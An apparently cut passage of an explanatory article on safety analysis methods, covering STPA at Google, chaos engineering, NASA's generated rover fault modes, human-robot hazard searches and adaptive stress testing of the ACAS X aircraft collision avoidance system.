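The 2021 outage began with a feedback problem. The usage figure was calculated through a complicated aggregation of data from several collectors, and engineers had paid much more attention to the rule for adjusting quotas than to this calculation. The engineers are also controllers, and one reason they might not stop too deep a cut is that nobody tells them about it. Holthaus, apparently describing the same outage, puts the delay at 30 days. There were signs that the cut was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them.

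The outage was only partly emergent, because the rightsizer and the delay both worked as designed but the usage figure was wrong. The outage is also weak evidence that STPA can predict failures, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say whether the analysis of the rightsizer came before it.

### A flaw in Google Maps that engineers found on paper

The analysis clearly came first for a Google Maps system that processes road closures. As Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) explain in *STPA for Software Systems*, an outside provider sends a file listing all current closures. A program compares it with the previous file and sends any differences to Google Maps.

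Suppose the first file lists I-95 and 14th Street, and the second adds 25th Street. The program sends a command to close 25th Street on the map, but the command fails. The third file drops I-95 but still lists 25th Street. Because 25th Street is in both the second and third files, the program finds no difference and never resends the command, so Google Maps continues to send drivers down a closed street.

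The team found this flaw by asking when it would be unsafe for the program not to add a closure. The answer was "when a closure in the file is missing from Google Maps". They then asked why the program might fail to add it, and saw that the program treated the previous file as a record of what was on the map. The revised design gives the program feedback about the closures that Google Maps actually shows. Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed. This slightly overstates the point, since the scenario starts with a failed command, but any large service has to expect some commands to fail.

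In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Theo Klein says the design had looked simple and reviewers were happy with it. He asked the developers for an hour and a half, and in that time they found about three flaws. The developers then asked for more sessions, and they found seven flaws in all. The exercise took about 27 hours across five engineers, including fixing the flaws, which only meant rewriting a design document.

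Thomas and colleagues give the figure as 26 hours and add that STPA prevented a major outage for all users in a region. The design shows that the flaw was real, but nobody can check whether STPA prevented an outage, because ordinary testing might have caught the flaw before launch. Thomas and colleagues allow for that possibility when they estimate that the flaws would otherwise have taken up weeks or months "in testing or post-launch".

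### Google's other results

Google first used STPA in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes a 2021 report on a pilot study by Falzone and John Thomas of MIT. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified defects. According to the report, doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That claim was made after the incidents had happened, and the engineers may have known what to look for.

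The same objection applies to a blog post at Entropic Thoughts. Its author, a self-described amateur outsider, applied STPA to the Amazon database outage of October 2025, using limited public information, and concluded that the method would have uncovered the problems beforehand. That may be right, but the author already knew how the system had failed. A stricter test would give an analyst the designs of ten services without revealing which had suffered outages.

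Other findings did come before any outage. The USENIX article reports hundreds of scenarios from some of Google's most complex systems, and each analysis took weeks of engineering time. Engineers addressed the scenarios with quick fixes and planned redesign. As with the Maps flaws, nobody knows how many would have led to an outage.

Thomas and colleagues also report that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. This could be the best evidence, because the outage shows that the flaw was real, and the analysts could not have fitted their finding to an outage that hadn't happened yet. But they don't name the outages or say how many other predictions the same analyses made. The claim also implies that nobody fixed these flaws in time.

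Apart from the blog post about Amazon, all of this evidence comes from Google and its collaborators at MIT, who want more engineers to use STPA. They don't report how many outages later occurred in systems they had analyzed with STPA, so readers can't tell what share of the dangerous flaws the analyses found.

### A fifth of an analysis

Klein and colleagues describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss. But Klein says on the Google podcast that the company usually does about 20% of an STPA, because the engineers have found so much by then. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, contrasts this with the approach at MIT, where people think about nuclear plants and aircraft carriers and expect to solve every problem. Google's Maps engineers assess scenarios mainly by how much they would cost to prevent, and also by how many ways they can arise. They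 avoid ranking scenarios by probability, which is hard to estimate without many samples.

These choices are reasonable for a company that ships software every day, but they give up much of the protection of a systematic method. A team that analyzed only the link between the rightsizer and the quota system might have fixed the usage figure without noticing that engineers got no warning of pending cuts.

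The light version takes little staff time. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation on a Google training program, describes an analysis by two facilitators and the program's owner. They met for about an hour a week for four months, roughly 50 staff hours in total, and called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

Training engineers to use STPA has been harder. Google began in 2021 with a class of 40. Holthaus reports that engineers found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but couldn't see how they applied to software. In a two-day workshop on control structures, each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since turned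 to shorter tutorials and recorded lessons with homework.

### Breaking a running service on purpose

Engineers can also look for such failures automatically through fault injection, in which a program deliberately breaks part of a system and engineers observe what happens. When they do this in a live service, they call it chaos engineering. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random.

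An experiment starts with a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests that succeed. The program then introduces a fault, such as shutting down a server, delaying messages or cutting a connection. It usually does this for a small part of the traffic and compares that part with the rest. If the measure drops too far, the program stops the experiment and engineers investigate. Otherwise, they can try a larger share of traffic or a worse fault.

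The difficulty is the number of combinations. A service with 100 components has 100 ways to lose one of them, 4,950 ways to lose two and 161,700 ways to lose three. At one experiment every ten minutes, trying all the triples would take about three years. Some programs use earlier results, or records of which components each request depends on, to skip combinations that cannot matter. Purely random fault injection uses neither to choose its next experiment.

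Fault injection could have found the Google Maps flaw. A program that blocked the command to close 25th Street, waited for the next file and compared it with the map would have detected the missing closure. But fault injection requires working code, while the STPA team needed only a design document. It also requires the right test for failure. Every request for directions would still have succeeded, so a tester who checked only whether requests succeeded would have missed the flaw.

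The quota outage is harder to find with random faults. A fault might shut down a data collector and, if the aggregation counted the missing data as zero, make the usage figure too low. But the rightsizer acts only when a service *consistently* uses less than its quota, so a fault of a few minutes might have no effect. Even if it did trigger a cut, the service would keep running normally during the delay. The experiment would end with a normal measurement, and the engineers would record a pass several weeks before the outage.

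Random injection would almost certainly miss the lack of a warning to engineers, because it can't block a message that the system was never designed to send. Someone would have to think of checking whether a pending cut produces a warning, and STPA prompts this kind of question. They could then feed a copy of the system a false usage figure, move its clock forward 30 days, and see whether anyone got a notice. Tests like this could also show which of the hundreds of scenarios from Google's analyses really happen.

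Even a cautious release to live users can miss a fault if nothing triggers it. ebellani's *Google Cloud's outage should not have happened* reproduces Google's account of a 2025 outage. On May 29, Google released new quota checks for a program called Service Control, region by region. The faulty code never ran during the release because it could only be triggered by a particular policy change. Shutting down servers at random would not have triggered it either.

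### STPA against older methods

Google's reports don't show whether its engineers would have found the same flaws with another method. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) examines this kind of question by comparing STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. In fault tree analysis, an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

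The students formed three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: the doors of a train, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Every method therefore met every system once, and no group analyzed the same system twice. For each task, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to write a list of safety requirements for the software. These were the average results:

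| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, as the researchers defined it | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time (minutes) | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The researchers defined recall as the number of requirements a method produced, divided by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to 100%. This would happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. With that kind of counting, three methods that produced identical lists would each score 33%. The figures therefore don't measure what share of the necessary requirements STPA found, but they do suggest that STPA groups wrote about 36% more requirements than FMEA groups.

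The STPA groups also took 23% more time, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. They used nearly all of their two hours and might have written more with more time. But the requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favored STPA. With only three group reports per method, one unusually good group could also have made a large difference.

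The time figures conflict with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is much less costly than traditional methods. But most of these students had little experience of safety analysis and worked on small systems. An experienced team might still save time with STPA on a large system, where an FMEA has to cover thousands of parts.

In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended practice for assessing the safety of civil aircraft that combines several methods, including FMEA and fault trees. They applied STPA to the aircraft wheel brakes that ARP 4761 uses in a worked example. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary of an MIT report on this comparison, STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones that involved software, human factors and operations.

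Using the same example makes the two analyses easy to compare, but the comparison favored STPA. The standard's analysis was an illustration, presumably kept simple, while the STPA team included the method's inventor and could read the standard's analysis first. The omissions are still informative because engineers learn the process from examples like this one. Measuring how much real aircraft assessments miss would require two equally skilled teams working without seeing each other's results.

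### Letting a language model write the first draft

Much of STPA is repetitive, which makes it well suited to language models. A control structure with 30 commands produces 120 questions in the third step alone. Mylius expects that a systematic method would let language models do more of the analysis and reduce the burden on human experts. This prediction is not evidence of how the models' drafts compare with analysts' work.

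A model's chances of finding a flaw probably depend on where the necessary facts are. The Google Maps flaw was visible in a design document, so a model that read the document carefully could have found it. But a design document might mention signs of a pending quota cut without recording that no engineer was watching them, so someone would have to ask the engineers. On the Google podcast, Klein describes STPA as a human-driven process and a "question-prompting engine". At Google, the people who built the system answer the questions.

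A useful experiment would give the same design to a model and a team of analysts, then mix their scenarios together. The system's developers could judge which scenarios were real without knowing who had written them, and group those that the same change would fix. Without this grouping, the model might score higher only because it described the same flaw in many ways.

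## A simulated rover with hand-listed and generated faults

A program can also list faults without a language model if someone first describes how each part of the system can fail. Hulse and Irshad, of NASA's Ames Research Center, tried this on a simulated rover that follows a line on the ground. They ran a short hand-written list of faults and two longer generated lists through the same simulator. Because the simulator worked out the consequences for all three lists, the comparison isolates one part of an FMEA, identifying the faults.

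### Building fault modes from fault states

In an FMEA, somebody names a fault mode outright, such as "the wheel is stuck". Hulse and Irshad instead ask the designer for fault states. These are numbers in the model's equations that have one value when a component is healthy and other values when it isn't. They gave the rover's drive system three:

- **Friction** makes the rover use more power to cover a given distance.
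- **Transfer** is how far the rover moves in one time step for a given amount of power.
- **Drift** is the error in the rover's direction of travel.

The designer finds fault states by going through the equations and asking how a fault could change each quantity. A fault might multiply the quantity, as when only half the power reaches the wheels, or add to it, as when a bent axle adds five degrees to every heading. Unlike an FMEA, this method works just as well for a new design with no record of breakdowns.

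A fault mode is then a combination of fault states (*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₘ) in which at least one is off nominal, meaning it differs from its healthy value. If each of *m* states can take *D* values, there are *D*ᵐ combinations. Only one is entirely healthy, so there are *D*ᵐ − 1 fault modes.

Suppose friction can be normal, high or very high, transfer can be full, half or zero, and the rover can drift left, right or not at all. That makes 3³ − 1 = 26 fault modes. Six of them have one state off nominal, 12 have two, and eight have all three. Many will produce the same behavior. For example, the rover doesn't move in any of the nine modes with zero transfer, whatever its friction and drift.

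The number of modes grows exponentially with the number of fault states. A machine with 30 fault states of three values each has about 2 × 10¹⁴ modes. The rover simulator ran about 31 modes a second, and at that speed running them all would take about 200,000 years. One shortcut Hulse and Irshad suggest is to limit how many states can be off nominal at once. With a limit of two, the same machine has only 1,800 modes, which would take about a minute to run, but the program would miss every failure that needs three or more faults together.

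### The rover experiment

The rover had to follow an L-shaped line to a goal. If it strayed more than a meter from the line, it could no longer detect the line and stopped, which the researchers counted as a crash. They introduced each fault at the same moment, in the middle of the turn, and only in the drive system.

The hand-written list had four modes: the whole rover stuck, its left side stuck, its right side stuck, and the motors disconnected from power. One generated list combined a few chosen values of each fault state, and the other combined closely spaced values across each state's whole range. The researchers grouped the runs with a clustering program that finds places where many end points lie close together and leaves isolated points unclustered.

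| | Hand-written list | Chosen values | Full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 5 | 35 | 1,099 |
| Computing time (seconds) | 0.24 | 0.96 | 35.10 |
| Clusters reached, out of six | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Unclustered scenarios | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Distance from the line (meters) | 0.3–1.4 | 0.3–1.3 | 0–1.6 |

The fifth scenario in the hand-written list is probably the run without a fault, which NASA's later code also counts. Hulse and Irshad treat the unclustered runs as a seventh cluster, so they give the shares of clusters as 43%, 71% and 100%.

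The full-range list also produced worse outcomes in clusters that the hand-written list had reached. In the largest cluster, where the rover stopped close to where the fault occurred, the worst hand-written fault took it 0.90 meters from the line, which does not count as a crash, while the worst generated fault took it 1.08 meters away, which does. A designer with only the hand-written list would have expected crashes in one of the six clusters, but all six contained them.

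The most interesting discovery was a rover that turned around and drove back along the line. This happened only at particular values of drift, and none of the 35 modes with chosen values produced it. A designer who had seen only the hand-written faults might require the rover to shut down whenever it strayed too far from the line, but a rover driving the wrong way along the line would never trigger that shutdown. Hulse and Irshad suggest that the rule also compare the rover's position with where it should be at that time.

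### How much the hand-written list missed

The full-range list could hardly have scored less than 100%. In NASA's published code, the clustering program pools the end points from all three lists, and nearly all of them come from the full-range list. By default, a cluster needs at least five end points close together, so the full-range list could have missed one only if several of the other 40 scenarios had ended up together in a place that none of its own 1,099 reached. The score therefore does not measure failures that all three lists missed. The hand-written list's score is more informative, because the simulator produced behavior that the list's four faults did not.

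The size of that gap changes, though, in two notebooks NASA has published that rerun the comparison with other versions of the model. *Paper JMD: Synthetic Mode Generation* has 1,330 generated modes and four clusters, and the hand-written list reaches two of the clusters, as many as the list of chosen values. *Synthetic Mode Generation* has 1,099 generated modes but only two clusters, and the hand-written list reaches both. The generated list still added something there, because 20 of its runs ended outside both clusters. These differences are a reason not to assume that experts would miss half the clusters in another system.

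The hand-written list is also a poor stand-in for expert hazard analysis. Hulse and Irshad apparently wrote it themselves, as a baseline for the method they were proposing, and it has four entries. The London hospital teams listed 50 failures each. A HAZOP team that applied "reverse" to the rover's motion would probably have written down "drives the wrong way along the line" within minutes. The team might have struggled to find a cause, and the simulator helps with that by giving the values of drift that turn the rover around. The experiment is better evidence that four faults are too few than that a program finds more failures than a competent team.

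People also did much of the work of producing the generated lists. Hulse and Irshad wrote the equations, chose the three fault states and set their ranges. They allowed faults only in the drive system, so a camera fault could not appear on any of the lists. Every fault began in the turn, so the lists also left out any drive fault that is harmless in a turn but dangerous on a straight. People using the method don't need to think of particular faults, but they still have to think of every quantity that can go wrong.

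Setting the ranges is also awkward. Hulse and Irshad give the example of a car designer choosing a range of operating temperatures. A range that is too narrow leaves out the heat wave that later disables the car, while one that is too wide adds many faults at temperatures no car will meet, below 100 K or above 4,000 K. Some combinations of values may be physically impossible even if each value is reasonable by itself, and Hulse and Irshad recommend using theory or laboratory data to exclude them.

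The modes also have no assigned probabilities. The rover turns around only within a narrow band of drift, so this failure could be extremely rare. But if a real rover's wheels tend to wear into that misalignment, it could be common. The number of simulated modes that lead to a failure doesn't show how often it would occur in practice.

These doubts would be easier to settle with a real rover and a record of its breakdowns. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the 1,099 modes would ever occur, or how many real faults are missing from all three lists. The study measures how thoroughly each list explored the model, not its recall of real faults.

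### Searching for severe and varied faults

The full-range list took only 35 seconds, but most of its runs were near-duplicates, and a slower simulator or a few more fault states would make the same approach impractical. An ordinary search for the worst failure tends to return many versions of the same failure, so it isn't a good substitute. In *Uncovering Hazards Using Multi-Objective Optimization to Explore the Faulty State-Space*, Girshfeld, Hulse and Irshad (2023) therefore searched the same rover's faults for a small set of modes that were both severe and different from one another.

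They scored each set on two measures. Severity is the sum of the distances by which the modes take the rover off the line. Uniqueness is the sum of each mode's distance from its nearest neighbor in the set, so a near-copy adds almost nothing. The overall score is a weighted sum of the two:

score = *w* × severity + (1 − *w*) × uniqueness

after scaling both to comparable sizes.

The search keeps a separate pool of candidate modes for each place in the set. In each round it alters and recombines the modes within each pool, then assembles 1,000 trial sets by taking one mode from every pool. Each mode gets the score of the best set it appeared in, and the better half of each pool survives. A mode that isn't severe in itself can therefore survive if it complements the others. The program simulates each new mode once and reuses the result in every later set.

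Over 20 runs, this method consistently scored higher than an ordinary evolutionary search, which alters whole sets at once, and both did better than random sampling. But Girshfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier exhaustive search of the rover took less computing time overall. In NASA's *Faulty State-Space Search Method Comparison*, a single run of the new method takes five minutes. The researchers argue that a search can find severe faults between the points of a fixed grid, and that stopping it earlier would still give a more useful set. That is plausible, but they compared the methods by the score that the search was designed to maximize, and didn't count how many of the earlier clusters it found.

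The results also depended heavily on the weight and on how the researchers measured difference. With all the weight on severity, the modes collapsed onto a single point. At equal weights, measuring differences between fault states produced a cluster of severe failures and one distant outlier, while measuring differences between the rover's final locations produced many severe failures in different places. The best setting depends on whether a designer wants to prevent faults, which requires a variety of causes, or wants the rover to recover from them, which requires a variety of effects.

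### Robots that work beside people

Engineers who install a robot next to a human worker have a similar problem, except that the disturbance usually comes from a person rather than a broken part. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, treats hazard analysis as a search for sequences of human actions that lead the robot to respond dangerously. A program controls a simulated worker, and the simulator scores each run by how close the robot came to the worker, how fast it was moving and how hard any collision was.

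Unlike the rover study, these experiments included safety flaws that Huck planted in the simulated workplaces. In one test, Huck varied how quickly the robot stopped after the worker crossed a light curtain, a safety device that detects anyone passing through it. When the curtain had no effect and collisions were common, random sampling found more dangerous sequences than a search guided by the risk score. As the robot reacted faster and collisions became rarer, the guided search did better than random sampling. Huck suggests this is probably because a guided search keeps returning to behavior already found to be risky, which wastes effort when danger is almost everywhere.

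Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, added an earlier step that does for human behavior roughly what Hulse and Irshad did for faults. They describe the worker and the robot in a simple formal model, which lists their possible states and the events that move them between states. Any state in which the robot is running while the worker is in the shared space counts as a possible collision. They then use an algorithm normally used to design controllers. It finds all the behavior from which a system can still reach a given set of desirable states. They give it the possible collisions as the "desirable" states, so it returns all the behavior that can lead to one.

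In one workplace, a laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes near, but the worker can press a button to override it. The formal model had 90 states and gave 22 dangerous sequences of up to ten events. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part and places it in front of the moving robot.

The formal model ignores timing, so some of these sequences may be harmless in practice. The researchers therefore run each one in a detailed simulator, but they script only the worker's actions. If they also scripted "the robot stops" before "the worker enters", the robot would always stop in time. They let the simulator determine the robot's reaction so they can see whether the robot brakes fast enough.

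In both test workplaces, with 500 simulation runs per method, this two-layer method found more dangerous sequences than random sampling or a guided search. The formal step took no more than a second, compared with about half an hour for the simulations. The comparison slightly favors the two-layer method, because the people who planted the flaws also wrote the formal model, and it includes one of those flaws, the override button, as a state. The comparison also counts sequences rather than flaws. The workplace with the scanner had only two planted flaws, a slow stop and the override button, so its dangerous sequences were mostly variations on those.

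Their second workplace, where a person and a robot assemble a part together, exposes the limits of the formal model. Huck and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the simulator:

| | Scanner workplace | Assembly workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous in both | 22 | 44 |
| Dangerous only in the simulator | 1 | 11 |
| Dangerous only in the formal model | 0 | 39 |

In the assembly workplace, the formal model caught 44 of the 55 sequences that the simulator showed to be dangerous, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms. The sequences it missed included some in which the worker, still bent over the workpiece, presses the start button with an elbow and the robot hits the worker's head. The formal model covered every combination of its listed actions, but these did not include pressing a button by accident. The guided search found these sequences because the simulated worker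 had a body that could bump into things. Huck and colleagues suggest dividing the simulation runs between the two methods, so that some of the search doesn't depend on what people thought to include in the formal model.

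## Searching an aircraft collision avoidance system for likely failures

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) became widespread in the mid-1990s and is the system in general use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). While ACAS X was still a prototype, researchers searched for the most likely ways it could fail to keep aircraft apart. Radar records show how often pilots turn, climb and descend near other aircraft, so this search could take probability into account, whereas NASA's generated rover faults had no probabilities.

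### Two systems and one kind of failure

TCAS follows a set of rules, which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and checks how soon and how closely they will pass. If the danger is great enough, it works out whether a climb or a descent would leave more vertical space, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It then gives the mildest instruction (known as a resolution advisory) that leaves enough room. As air traffic grew, TCAS issued more and more unnecessary alerts. Engineers found this hard to fix, because a small change to one rule could affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways they couldn't predict.

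ACAS X instead uses a table that scores every possible advisory in each situation. A situation is defined by the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the last advisory, and the time until they are close horizontally. A computer calculates the scores in advance by working backwards from a collision, with a large penalty for colliding and small penalties for alerting the pilot or reversing an advisory. In flight, ACAS X averages the scores across possible situations to account for uncertainty about the other aircraft, then chooses the advisory with the best average.

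In both systems, one aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft don't both move in the same direction.

Testers look for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision. Counting near collisions lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

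ACAS X is safer than TCAS when measured by the rate of near collisions in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA figures from about six million simulated encounters, which show 2.2 near collisions per 10,000 encounters with TCAS and 1.7 with ACAS X. In another set of encounters, ACAS X halved the number of alerts.

### Why plain simulation struggles

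Rates of about two in 10,000 are high enough to measure with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the simulator many times with random inputs. This method works poorly for rarer failures, such as a near collision that requires an unusual combination of maneuvers and happens once in ten million encounters.

The 3/*n* rule for clean random trials shows how many runs this takes. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is approximately e^(−*np*), and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

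e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The tester therefore needs 30 million runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in ten million, which takes 347 days at one run per second. If the rate is exactly one in ten million, a million runs have about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure. Measuring that rate to within about 10% requires around 100 failures, which takes about a billion runs.

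The number of clean runs required also depends on the formula. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests a bound called Hoeffding's inequality for a test without failures. The bound is valid, but it doesn't account for how little rare events vary from one sample to the next. For a rate of one in ten million, it would require about 184 trillion clean runs instead of 30 million.

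### Three tasks for a search

A search program can avoid wasting most of its runs on safe encounters. What it should look for depends on which of the survey's three tasks it is performing: finding any sequence of disturbances that leads to failure (falsification), finding the most likely such sequence, or estimating the total probability of failure.

Falsification is too easy to be of much use for aircraft. A pilot who suddenly dives at a passing aircraft can cause a near collision that no advisory could prevent, and a program that can choose any maneuver will soon find this dive.

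The most likely failure is more useful to a designer. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that its probability is also an upper limit for any other single failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, a million others could each have a probability of one in ten billion, which adds up to one in 10,000. The limit also holds only if the program has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can converge on a less likely one.

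Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, argue for estimating the failure probability first, because doing so also produces a set of failures from which to pick the most likely. They applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and the results supplement the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They had only two inputs to vary, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. An encounter between aircraft involves a new set of maneuvers every second, which makes the failure probability much harder to estimate.

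### How adaptive stress testing works

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely failure. The method treats the search as a game in which a program chooses the disturbances and scores points for causing likely failures.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the researchers could run it but not inspect its internal state. They connected it to models of the sensors, pilots and aircraft. The simulation advanced one second at a time. At each step, it drew random pilot commands, such as a turn or a change in climb rate, from a statistical model of real flights.

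A computer generates such random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. The search program controlled the encounter by choosing a seed for each second. It couldn't save the simulator's hidden state, but it could return to any moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the same seeds. It therefore used the list of seeds so far as the state.

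The program received a reward at each step:

- **During the encounter:** log *p*(*x*), where *x* is the latest set of pilot commands and *p*(*x*) is its probability in the statistical model.
- **At the end, after a near collision:** a fixed reward of zero or more.
- **At the end, without a near collision:** −*d*, where *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.01, and their logarithms add up to ln 0.01, or −4.6. A sequence ten times less likely scores −6.9, so the program prefers the likelier one. One near collision in the study had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which gives a score of about −40. A likelier encounter in which the aircraft missed each other by 1,000 feet would score below −1,000 if the program measured *d* in feet. The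 program therefore looks for a near collision first and only then for a likelier one. (These likelihoods are probability densities, so they can rank similar encounters but don't give the chance that one will happen.)

To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also features in programs that play board games. Each simulated encounter adds to a tree of seed sequences:

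1. **Selection.** Starting from the first second, the program picks the known seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *Q* is the average reward that followed this seed, *N* is the number of visits to this point in the encounter, and *n* is how often the program has tried the seed. The second term favors neglected seeds, and the constant *c* sets how strongly.
2. **Expansion.** The program sometimes adds a new seed instead. With the researchers' settings, it could have about 25 seeds at a point that it had visited 100 times. Without such a limit, it would keep trying new seeds and never learn which of the old ones were promising.
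3. **Rollout.** Once the program leaves the part of the tree it knows, it picks random seeds until the aircraft nearly collide or 50 steps have passed.
4. **Update.** It adds up the rewards and corrects the averages along the path. It also keeps a copy of the best sequence so far.

After 2,000 simulations of an encounter between two aircraft, the program returned its best sequence, which the researchers could replay second by second. One limitation is that consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, may produce completely different maneuvers, so the program can't make a dangerous turn slightly sharper. It can only keep a promising beginning and try other ways to continue.

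The tree search still did far better than random simulation. On 100 starting positions, it found more near collisions as the researchers gave it more computing time, while random simulation found none in the same time.

### The near collisions it found

In the main test, Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. That 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the starting positions favored near collisions and the program searched for ways to cause them. In each of the other 82 encounters, the program may have missed a failure, or none may have been possible from that starting position.

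The researchers sorted the near collisions into groups by hand. Several depended on when the aircraft crossed in altitude. In one of these, ACAS X advised the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began climbing from below and brought them closer together. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot needed another three seconds to react, and the near collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The failure was emergent because it took both the pilot's delay and the crossing to make the original advice unsafe.

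In another group, one aircraft turned unusually fast, which left less time to react. In others, a pilot maneuvered against the advisory before obeying it, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Most near collisions had more than one cause, so the groups overlap.

A search of another 100 encounters, this time with three aircraft flying towards the same point, found near collisions in 25. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. If an aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In the most interesting failure, which occurred in a few encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X told them all to keep to the same vertical rate, and they flew towards one another without gaining any vertical separation.

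An engineer who tested only two aircraft would never see this failure, just as someone who ran only one bookseller's pricing program would never see a price spiral. But the ACAS X developers already knew about it, and they and the TCAS developers were working on a fix. That happened to be useful for measuring recall, because a known problem can serve as a planted fault. The program found it without any hint from the researchers, which is good evidence that the method can find real emergent failures. Lee and colleagues don't identify any other group as new to the developers, so the result doesn't show that the search found anything the experts had missed. They also don't estimate how many groups the search missed, as software testers sometimes do for undiscovered bugs.

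### Searching for differences from TCAS

To compare ACAS X with TCAS, the researchers ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds. The program scored points when the aircraft nearly collided in one simulator and stayed apart in the other. It searched 2,700 encounters for failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and another 2,700 for the reverse. For each encounter, it returned the ten highest-scoring sequences.

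| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Sequences with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters they came from | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the program found 39% more near collisions for TCAS, but several of these could come from the same encounter and be variants of one failure. If each encounter counts once, the program found near collisions in more than twice as many encounters for TCAS. The FAA's random simulations also found that TCAS did worse. Neither the 39% nor the twofold difference measures how often the systems fail in practice.

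The individual cases are more useful to a designer than the totals. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts, but in some encounters one aircraft was climbing so fast that the alert came too late. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued advisories just as they crossed and then reversed the advisories. Because each pilot responded a few seconds late, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near collision.

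### Estimating a probability from a biased sample

The number of failures a search finds can't serve directly as an estimate of the failure rate, because the program deliberately looks in dangerous places. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws sequences of disturbances *X* from a distribution *q* in which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight of *p*(*X*) / *q*(*X*), its probability in real life divided by its probability under *q*:

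estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*X*) / *q*(*X*) over the failing runs

Suppose one aircraft makes a sudden climb in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and the tester makes it happen in half of the simulated ones. Each run with a climb has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 30 of 1,000 runs include a climb and end in a near collision, the estimated probability of such an encounter is 30 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or six in a million. Random simulation would need about 170,000 runs on average to produce one.

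The correction works only if *q* leaves every kind of failure possible, and in practice the sample also has to include each kind. The method is right on average, but any one estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose another kind of near collision happens without a sudden climb, once in every 100,000 encounters. The 500 runs without a climb have only a 0.5% chance of including one, so the tester will usually report six in a million when the true figure is 16 in a million. If one does turn up, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2,000 in a million.

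Testers can also let a program choose *q*. Researchers have done this for aircraft collision avoidance using the cross-entropy method, which the survey describes. The program starts with a *q* close to real life, runs a batch of simulations and keeps the most dangerous ones, perhaps a tenth. It adjusts *q* to make encounters like those more common, then repeats. But if the first dangerous encounters all involve climbs, the next batch will contain more climbs, and the program may never find a failure that involves turns.

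### Finding the same failure again and again

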